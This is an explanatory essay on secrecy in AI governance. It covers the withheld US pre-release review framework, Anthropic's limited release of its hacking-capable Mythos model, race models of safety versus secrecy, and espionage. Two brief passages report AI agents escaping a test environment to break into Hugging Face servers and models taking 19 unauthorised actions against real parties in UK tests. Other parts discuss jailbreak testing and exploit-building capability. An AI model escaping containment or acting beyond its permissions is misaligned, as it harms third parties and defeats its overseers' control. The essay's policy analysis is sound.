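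Much of what the public knows comes from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August cites them as saying that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a risk to national security, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the review, the developer keeps the model in a high-security environment, logs who uses it and limits its own employees' access. The limit on employees could matter a great deal because it would restrict internal deployment, which most AI rules barely address. But outsiders cannot tell how strict the limit is or whether anyone enforces it.

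The framework explicitly does not apply to open models once their developers have released them. This makes it less effective at denying capabilities to adversaries, since some of the best open models are Chinese and anyone can download them. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the lobbyist Joseph Hoefer responds that a system for voluntary cooperation before release was never suited to Chinese models, and that the administration was still negotiating restrictions on their use separately.

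### The effort to obtain it

Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It asked for the framework's text, terms of participation, participants, access criteria and legal authority, but not for the classified tests or thresholds. A week later, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework, according to Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

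The White House science office quickly released the first records, 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, could learn little from them except that two senior technology officials had taken part in the discussions.

In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, replied for all four agencies that it had found 30 relevant records and would release none of them, even in part. It supplied an index describing each record, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises that index.

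| Records | Pages | Dates | Stated grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework | 7 | 31 July | National security; the 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; presidential and internal deliberations or legal advice |
| A draft executive order on AI security | 7 | 24 May | Presidential and internal deliberations or legal advice |
| 28 messages, nearly all emails, telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

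The contents remain secret, but the dates show that officials were choosing who could use a covered model before they had finished the rules for choosing. By 25 June, they were telling companies which partners could have early access, a day before OpenAI's limited launch and five weeks before the framework was final. When Protect Democracy asked for the legal authority behind the programme, the only record the government listed was a draft order written nine days before Trump signed the final one.

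The national security ground is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, because the exemption the government cited applies only to properly classified information. Either officials classified the framework later, or the official was mistaken or imprecise about its status. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's grounds.

### How good the government's reasons are

The government's case for secrecy is strongest for the names of trusted partners. A foreign intelligence service that wants an unreleased hacking model could try to steal it from the developer, but a bank or power company with early access might be easier to break into, and a published list of partners would help the service choose targets. The government also says it compiled the names from confidential customer lists that companies gave it for security purposes, and companies might stop sharing such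 lists if officials published them.

But officials could explain how they choose partners without naming any. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration giving early access to the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee just before an election. Nobody has shown that this has happened. A published rule limiting early access to, for example, operators of critical infrastructure would forbid such favoritism and give foreign spies little help.

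The case for withholding all seven pages of the framework is weaker. Some passages may show how the government guards models during a review, and a thief could use that information. Others define which models are covered or say that open models are exempt, and Axios has already reported the gist of those. The government still says it cannot separate any part for release. Officials can reasonably want private legal advice while drafting an order, but a citizen can ask what law authorises a finished programme without asking to see that advice.

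Protect Democracy argues that secret rules disable the usual means of holding officials to account. Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and a company refused early access cannot challenge the refusal if it doesn't know the criteria. GOLD EAGLE, the government's new clearinghouse for software flaws, depends on liability protections that Congress was already debating whether to renew in August. Legislators did not know which companies took part or on what terms.

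Secrecy may also make the reviews worse. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. By late August, OpenAI had published a 37-page account of the failure, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research had published an independent one. Other developers could learn from both accounts, but they could not find out whether the government's review tests for this kind of escape. They might therefore repeat its tests or skip tests they wrongly assume it includes. Axios' sources say the framework contains no process for reporting such incidents to the public.

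### Whether secret rules favour large companies

A company that has not read the rules must guess at them when planning a launch. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, points out that only big companies have read the framework, and that officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports a further worry that customers will come to prefer "government-approved" closed models.

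However, the framework may burden large companies most. Less advanced models and open models appear to fall outside it, so a smaller competitor can release a product without a 30-day review. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than competition from Chinese models.

Much depends on whether customers treat the review as a seal of approval, and it is too early to know. An uninvited company whose closed model is approaching the state of the art has the clearest disadvantage. It may be subject to the review, but it can't look up the threshold, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* predicted that such companies would struggle to decide whether to opt in. Customers can be at a disadvantage too. If one of two rival software companies is a trusted partner, it can find and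 fix its flaws weeks before the other, which may never learn why it fell behind.

### What has become public since

On 29 September, AI companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, but the secrecy about the review continued. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. A month after the signing, the government refused to release any of the 30 records. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Some members of Congress want to move the work elsewhere. Nolan quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors a bill to put oversight of frontier AI under civilian leadership, arguing that it belongs in an agency where people can see and question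 it.

### China and the United Kingdom

China has published more of its rules for releasing AI than the United States has, but China's rules are compulsory and serve censorship as well as security. Since August 2023 companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow published regulations, and those whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The regulator publishes lists of approved services, which had 302 entries by the end of 2024. How the rules are applied can still be unclear to companies. In July 2024 the *Financial Times* quoted an employee of a Chinese AI company whose model had failed its first review for reasons the company did not fully understand. The company asked others for advice, made adjustments and passed months later.

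The regulations do not cover systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, and much less is known about military use. In 2025, Reuters reported on procurement notices and patents showing that the Chinese military has sought to use models from the AI company DeepSeek, but these documents do not show how well the models work. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told the country's leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. Yet Beijing evidently does not treat every advanced model as a state secret, since Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba publish the weights of some of their best models.

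The United Kingdom tests frontier models through its AI Security Institute, a government body that depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. The institute said in 2024 that it would publish some of its findings but keep the details of its methods confidential so that developers could not manipulate the results. It has since published even embarrassing findings, and Nolan reports that in the summer of 2026 it disclosed 19 unauthorised actions that two models had taken against real people and organisations during its cybersecurity tests. It named the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and admitted that it had given them internet access and switched off important safeguards.

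British openness also has limits. The Freedom of Information Act does not apply to the intelligence agencies, and officials who disclose the agencies' secrets can go to prison, so the institute publishes little about how those agencies use AI. But the institute and the NSA test some of the same models for the same kind of danger, and the institute has shown that a government can publish its findings while keeping its test methods secret.

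## Who may use a model that is announced but withheld

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at breaking into computer systems, and said that it did not plan to make it generally available. It gave access to about 50 organisations so that they could repair important software before anyone else had a similar tool. No law required this, and according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, neither did the company's safety policy.

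### What the model could do

To take advantage of a software flaw, an attacker must find it and then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to crash or take over a computer. Earlier models had become good at finding flaws but were poor at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic ran on known flaws in the Firefox browser. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

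Nearly all of Mythos Preview's 181 successful attempts to break into Firefox used the same two flaws, which Firefox's developer, Mozilla, had already fixed, and the test left out some of the protections of a real browser. But Mythos Preview still beat the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws from the test. In a separate test on open-source programs, whose code anyone can read and reuse, it took full control of ten fully updated programs, while the older models did not take full control of any.

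The model also found thousands of serious zero-days (flaws unknown to the people who could fix them), including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic spent less than $20,000 on a thousand runs of its OpenBSD search. Carlini and colleagues add that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit one evening and had a working one the next morning.

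In outside tests, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but it failed in a simulation of industrial control equipment. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the model as a step up over earlier ones. The institute also found that the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*.

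### Who received it

The launch partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's access programme, were the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Nvidia, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or word fragments) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

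Partners could use the model only for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic monitored their use for signs of misuse, such as building a computer worm, but did not automatically block any requests, because defenders often have to do the same things as attackers. Once an organisation had access, the safeguards were therefore Anthropic's vetting and monitoring.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company declined to name the new members, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* cites a *Financial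 Times* report that the countries were friendly to the United States and included France, India and Japan. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

Everyone else had to wait, including most of the world's hospitals, banks, governments and independent security researchers. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 participants were at most about one in a thousand of them.

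### Flaws in classified American systems

American intelligence agencies also tested the model through Project Glasswing. On 23 June an unnamed official told the Associated Press that the model had identified flaws in highly sensitive government systems within hours (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official added that this did not mean the model could exploit them in that time.

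Senator Mark Warner had given a more alarming account at a hearing on 11 June. He said the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours, and attributed the claim to the general who heads the NSA. The difference matters because many flaws do not let an attacker in. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, so the public cannot tell which account is right.

Even the milder version supports giving defenders access first, since a foreign intelligence service with the same model could have found the same flaws. But the NSA also spies on foreign computers, and an agency that tests such a tool on its own systems learns what the tool could do to other people's systems.

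### The defenders' head start

Carlini and colleagues expect that models like Mythos will eventually help defenders more than attackers, because developers will use them to remove flaws before shipping software. The danger is in the transition, while old software still has many flaws that a model can find. Restricted release is meant to get defenders through this period by giving chosen users time to find flaws, developers time to write fixes, and everyone who runs the software time to install them before attackers get a similar capability.

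The plan protects a computer only if its owner installs the fix before attackers get a similar model. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months. Suppose it takes two months to find and confirm a flaw and three to write a fix, which is roughly the 90 days that the software industry usually allows. Users would then have one month to install the fix if attackers get a similar model after six months, and seven months if it takes them twelve. A hospital that updates its machines twice a year could easily miss the first deadline but would meet the second.

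Finding flaws was quicker than fixing them. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's first progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 in a single version of Firefox. Open-source projects had more trouble keeping up, because many rely on volunteers who must check each report, write a fix and make sure it breaks nothing else. Some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

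Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Fixed, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
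| Reported but not known to be fixed | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog of unfixed flaws tripled in just over five months. Maintainers fixed about 23 flaws a week, and at that rate they would need almost four years to clear it even if Anthropic reported nothing new. The true backlog may be smaller, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and because Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of the reports without an independent check, so some may be mistaken. But its models had found almost 38,000 possible flaws by November, most of which it had not yet reported, and a thief who stole that list would not need the model to find them.

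Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws faster than organisations that depend on volunteers. In three weeks, Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Early access to a withheld model therefore helps organisations with their own engineers most and those that depend on volunteers least.

A fix protects users only once they install it. Releasing it can help attackers at first, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what changed. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could write exploits for publicly known flaws that many users had not yet fixed. Three security organisations warned in a joint report that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term by attackers using AI, according to CyberScoop.

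### If word of a flaw leaks early

The plan also depends on keeping each flaw secret until users have installed the fix. That secrecy would fail if, for example, researchers found a critical flaw in a programming language that a large share of the world's websites use, and word of it leaked just as the language's developers released a fix.

The first two steps of the defenders' plan would have worked, but the leak would leave less time for the third. Once attackers know that a program has a critical flaw, they can use their own models to look for it, and website owners may have days instead of months to install a fix. A large broadcaster has staff who can restrict a site and update it overnight, but a small shop whose website was built by a contractor years ago may not know which programming language it uses. Such sites can stay exposed long after news coverage of the flaw ends.

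Anthropic can choose partners it trusts to keep quiet, but its vetting doesn't affect researchers who find a flaw using another company's model.

### Whether the restriction was justified

In *Claude Mythos*, Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argues for withholding the model. If anyone with a credit card could have used it, he says, attackers would have had unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software, including every major operating system and browser. He contrasts this with GPT-2, an early language model that turned out to be harmless, because OpenAI withheld it out of general caution while Anthropic had specific test results to worry about. Withholding the model also doesn't limit its benefits to the partners, since a fix to Firefox or Linux protects everyone who installs it.

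Critics doubt that Mythos Preview was exceptional. In their letter against the government's June directive, more than 100 security experts wrote that Anthropic's Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier goes further and denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. If attackers already have good alternatives, withholding one model protects the public less.

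However, Anthropic worried more about the model's skill at building exploits than about its skill at finding flaws. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) lists exploit-building as one of the primary reasons for the restriction. Epoch AI, a research group, gathered about fifteen public tests of hacking ability and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits. Anthropic could therefore be right to hold the model back even if Schneier is right about finding flaws.

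Schneier also objects that Anthropic withholds the details and asks people to trust it. The company had a good reason to withhold them at launch, when more than 99% of the flaws were still unfixed. As a partial substitute for the details, it published hashes of its findings. A hash is a short code calculated from a document, and in practice nobody can produce a different document with the same code. When Anthropic publishes a finding, anyone can check whether it matches the hash. A match shows that the company had the document when the hash appeared, but not that the flaw was serious. The dates in Anthropic's list are weaker evidence, because they come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it listed the hash.

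Outsiders who checked the list found problems. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a review for the security company VulnCheck, counted 202 fixed flaws in the detailed list, while Anthropic's summary gave 421. Claude had rated 91.5% of the flaws as high or critical, but the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws, so about half were still serious by their count. The review came almost five months after the launch, and most outside researchers still could not run the model on the same code.

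The choice of partners is harder to defend. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, so early use of the best tool gave them an advantage over competitors Anthropic did not choose. Limiting partners to cybersecurity work does not reduce this advantage, because cybersecurity is their business. A partner bank also used the model to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, and a bank outside the programme would not have had that help.

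Anthropic benefited too, because it could sell the model while keeping it from criminals. In April it suggested that an independent body might eventually be best suited to this kind of work, but in October it was still running its own vetting programme.

Anthropic also had the model before its partners did. Its staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. During that time, the company and a few early testers knew of a growing number of flaws in the software that governments, banks and newspapers use. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic could in theory have exploited them. Nothing suggests that it did, but outsiders could not have objected because they did not know about the model.

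### How long the restriction lasted

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a successor in two versions, Claude Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model. In Fable 5, separate AI systems check each request, and if it concerns hacking, biology or chemistry, an older and weaker model usually answers instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 answers the hacking questions itself. OpenAI was already giving vetted defenders a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer limits.

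A week before the release, Anthropic wrote that it did not yet have strong enough safeguards to release such a model and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. It had also reported "swift progress" on the safeguards on 28 May, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026), so they may have been almost ready. Outsiders competing for rewards tested the safeguards for more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak, a trick that reliably defeats them. But the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief first test.

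Anthropic then widened access to the hacking abilities in stages. In August it let business customers use Mythos 5 to scan their own code. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that these customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but cannot give the model other instructions, so they cannot ask it for an exploit. This service could help many of the small organisations that Project Glasswing left out, if they can pay for it and have someone to install the fixes. In October Anthropic let security professionals apply for three levels of direct access.

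The public waited nine weeks for a model that was as capable as Mythos Preview for most purposes. Use for hacking was still restricted eight months after the announcement, though far more people could apply for an exemption. By December the public had Fable 5.2 and vetted organisations had Mythos 5.2.

Cheaper models have since caught up. In a hacking test reported in Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.6% with its safeguards off, against 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Customers can buy Opus 5.5, but its safeguards limit what it will do for them. Anthropic withheld a whole model in April, whereas it now sells models widely and blocks certain answers. This gives the public much more of the benefit, but it also lets attackers test the safeguards every day, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without them.

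## What rivals learn, and whether secrecy makes a race safer

Governments and companies often defend secrecy about AI by arguing that it keeps rivals behind, so the leader can use part of its lead to make AI safe. But teams that hide their progress can misjudge each other, as American scientists did when they feared a German atomic bomb. A team that wrongly believes a rival is close may skip safety tests needlessly. Secrecy also achieves little if rivals steal the secret, copy the product or have the same idea themselves.

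### A race in which teams can skimp on safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to study how knowledge of rivals affects safety. In its model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ*. It then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

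A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A team can gain at most one point by giving up all its precautions, so when *µ* is large, capability usually decides the race and skipping precautions helps little.

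The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *es* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But the team would have won with probability 1/*n* anyway, and in those cases the cut lowers its payoff by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/*µ* = 1/*n*, so every team chooses *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1.

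If each team knows only its own capability *x*, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. Suppose there are two teams with *e* = 1, and guess that safety is proportional to capability, so *s* = *ax*. A team that cuts its safety by *ε* overtakes rivals up to *ε*/(1 − *a*) stronger than itself, because stronger rivals are also more careful. This raises its chance of winning by *ε*/((1 − *a*)*µ*), and each extra win is worth *ax*. The cut also reduces the value of a win by *ε* in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which have probability *x*/*µ*. The gain and loss are equal when *a* = 1/2, so each team's safety is half its capability, up to a maximum of 1.

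If all teams know each other's capabilities, only the gap *Δ* between the top two matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team must choose a safety level below *s* − *Δ*, so it can expect at most *s* − *Δ* from winning. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − *e*)*s*. It therefore doesn't try to overtake when *Δ* is at least *es*, and the leader can choose a safety level of up to *Δ*/*e* and still win.

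The table gives the results for any number of teams, with *K* standing for *e*(*n* − 1) + 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Risk of disaster | Risk if *n* = 2, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | *µ*/(*en*) | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) if *µ* < *en*, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Only their own | *x*/*K* | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)*K*) if *µ* < *K*, otherwise *K*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) | 1/3 |
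| Everyone's | *Δ*/*e* | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), plus (*µ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*µ*ⁿ) if *µ* > *e* | 5/12 |

The last column describes two bitter enemies with capabilities between 0 and 2. If neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*) = 2/2 = 1, which is complete safety. If each knows only its own capability, the stronger team wins. The higher of two random numbers between 0 and 2 averages 4/3, so the winner's safety averages 2/3 and the average risk is 1/3. If both teams know both capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever the gap is below 1, which happens in three races out of four. A gap of *Δ* has probability density (2 − *Δ*)/2 and a risk of 1 − *Δ*, and integrating their product from 0 to 1 gives an average risk of 5/12.

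A leader that knows its rival is close will cut precautions to stay ahead. Suppose the two teams' capabilities are 1.9 and 1.8. A leader that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of 95%, since it will probably win. If it also knows its rival's capability, it lowers that level to 10%. But the same knowledge improves safety when the teams are far apart. With capabilities of 1.2 and 0.1, a leader that knows only its own chooses 60%, while one that knows both can be completely safe.

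This supports secrecy less than it may seem to. A team that hides its capability from rivals still knows it, so secrecy doesn't produce the safest case, in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In the example, secrecy lowers the risk from 5/12 to 1/3, or by about 8 percentage points. Armstrong and colleagues also found that openness can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and capability matters little. With two teams and both *e* and *µ* at 0.5, the risk is 78% if teams know only their own capability and 67% if they know everyone's.

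The number of teams can matter more than what they know. With five bitter enemies and *µ* = 2, the formulas give a risk of 60% when nobody knows anything and about 67% in both other cases. Secrecy among the five makes almost no difference, but merging into two teams would lower the risk greatly.

### Adding luck

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, so even a tiny lead is decisive. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. They kept the scores but let the weaker of two states sometimes win. If one state's score is higher than the other's by *d*, its chance of winning is

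1 / (1 + exp(−*md*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one. With a lead of 0.1, a state wins 52% of the time if *m* is 1, 65% if it is 6 and 88% if it is 20.

When two bitter enemies are nearly tied, cutting safety by *ε* raises a state's chance of winning by *mε*/4, and winning is worth *s*, the state's safety level. The cut also makes winning worth *ε* less, and because the state would have won half the time anyway, it loses *ε*/2 on average. The gain and loss balance at *s* = 2/*m*. Two equal states that know they are equal therefore choose a safety level of 50% if *m* is 4, but only 10% if *m* is 20. When luck matters more, *m* is smaller and a state gains less by cutting safety, so it cuts less.

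Secrecy then creates a danger that is hard to see in the earlier model. Under private knowledge, a weak state suspects that it is behind and takes risks to catch up. This rarely does harm if the stronger state always wins, but when luck also affects the outcome, the reckless weak state sometimes wins and builds a dangerous system. If it had known that it was hopelessly behind, it might have given up the race and kept its precautions. In an example with *µ* = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below about 6, and more dangerous when *m* is above that.

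So disagreements about secrecy may come from disagreements about how decisive a small lead in AI would be. Several companies now sell comparable models, and one that falls behind for a few months usually stays in business, which suggests a low *m*. But someone who expects AI to start improving itself rapidly may think a three-month lead will decide everything, and so has a stronger case for hiding how close the race is.

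The historical evidence for the model is thin. Emery-Xu and colleagues give one example for each of the four combinations of gap size (small or large) and knowledge (public or private). After the Soviet Union publicly launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, the United States, a close second, hurried to launch its own within four months. South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and did not set off a race with its neighbours. These cases illustrate the theory, but the countries differed in many other ways.

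An experiment supports part of the theory and casts doubt on another part. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who raced in pairs. Each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but they raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players were more likely to move unsafely after their opponent had done so. They also tended to take more risks when behind, whereas in the model with luck, a state that knows it is far behind becomes more careful.

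That result is tentative. The study's two preregistered predictions, about the level of risk and players' attitudes to it, failed, and the findings about opponents and race position come from later exploration of the data. The effect of race position was statistically significant in one version of the full analysis but not in another. Players could also see each other's moves throughout, so the experiment did not test the effect of secrecy.

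### What the models leave out

Both models count only accidents as disasters. By their definition, a team that builds a working AI and uses it to take over a country has succeeded. Its rivals may dislike the outcome, but the models leave out the people who live under the winner. In the two-team example, secrecy lowers the risk of an accident by one twelfth. If it also raised the chance of a takeover by more than one twelfth, and a takeover were as bad as an accident, the public would be worse off. Secrecy could raise that chance because people who don't know about a system can't object to how its owner uses it.

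Both also leave out agreements. Armstrong and colleagues mention in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust. In a preprint of their paper, Emery-Xu and colleagues list agreements, voluntary disclosure and spying as topics for later work. The omission is serious because teams that could bind each other to be careful would not have to accept the result of the race. Agreements became a practical question in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for slowing frontier AI development and the leaders of several other AI companies voiced support.

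In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied whether two companies could slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company can race or keep pace with safety research. Racing is more profitable but exposes both companies to a disaster that would end their business. Restraint can last if each company expects the other to start racing as soon as it sees a violation.

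Secrecy delays that response. In one version of the model, a company sees its rival's new capabilities only when the rival deploys them, so a cheat can build a lead before anyone notices. Suppose a company gains $1 billion for each month it races in secret and loses $5 billion when its rival finds out and starts racing too. It will keep the agreement if deployment would reveal a violation after three months, but break it if that would take nine. Daniel Kokotajlo guessed that the actual gap between internal and public capabilities was three to nine months.

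The effect depends on how dangerous racing is. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the danger is small, companies won't restrain themselves however quickly they learn about each other. If the danger is large enough, restraint can survive however slowly they learn. In between, restraint can survive only if they learn quickly. Even then, they may all still race, since no company wants to slow down alone.

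A leader might also reward a laggard for staying out of the race. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Because the laggard can resume racing if the leader stops sharing, the bargain can work even when the leader can't credibly promise to pay the laggard instead. Neither side needs to monitor the other perfectly. But when the prize is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the two sides is neither too large nor too small, and they will find it hard to judge that gap if they hide their progress.

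A race can also make its participants more secretive. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that this is likely, and that the added secrecy in turn weakens public debate about the risks. A comparison of equally fast races with and without secrecy would miss the effect of racing on secrecy.

### What AI companies know about each other

AI companies don't fit any of the three conditions. They know how their own models score on tests, so they are not wholly ignorant, although nobody knows how much work remains before AI can do everything a person can. Knowledge about models on sale is nearly public, because competitors can buy access and test them. Companies mostly have to guess about models that a competitor has built but not announced, so knowledge about the newest models is mostly private. OpenAI and Anthropic made it a little more public when they published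 their pretraining records in late 2026.

Guesses about a secretive rival can be badly wrong. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the US Air Force privately estimated in 1957 that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake by boasting that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He apparently hoped to discourage the Americans, but his boasts gave them a reason to race, and they rushed to catch up. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

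A company can also reveal its position without meaning to. Haotian Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) considers a laboratory that discovers a danger and can prove it to the public. The warning lets defenders protect themselves, but it also suggests that the laboratory has an advanced model. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026 did both. OpenAI expanded its own programme for vetted cybersecurity users soon afterwards, though the public record does not show that the announcement was the reason.

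In this model, rivals should not assume that a laboratory that issues a warning is ahead. Laboratories that are far ahead have the most to lose if a rival speeds up, so they issue warnings less often. Suppose 70% of the laboratories that discover a danger are ahead of their rivals. Perhaps only half of all warnings would then come from a leader. A rival that understands this will speed up after some warnings and ignore others.

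Rewarding laboratories for warnings can backfire. It produces more warnings, but Haotian Ding finds that it can also make rivals more likely to speed up after each one. If a laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the expected risk even after accounting for the rival's response. Warning a limited audience confidentially can reduce how often public warnings prompt rivals to speed up.

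### What theft achieves

Rivals can learn secrets through espionage. The best-documented case in AI is Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said he began copying files three years later, while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), he took thousands of pages about the hardware and software Google's data centres use to train large AI models, including alleged chip blueprints.

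A jury convicted Linwei Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out all seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He let the trade-secret convictions stand, and in September he sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison (Miller 2026).

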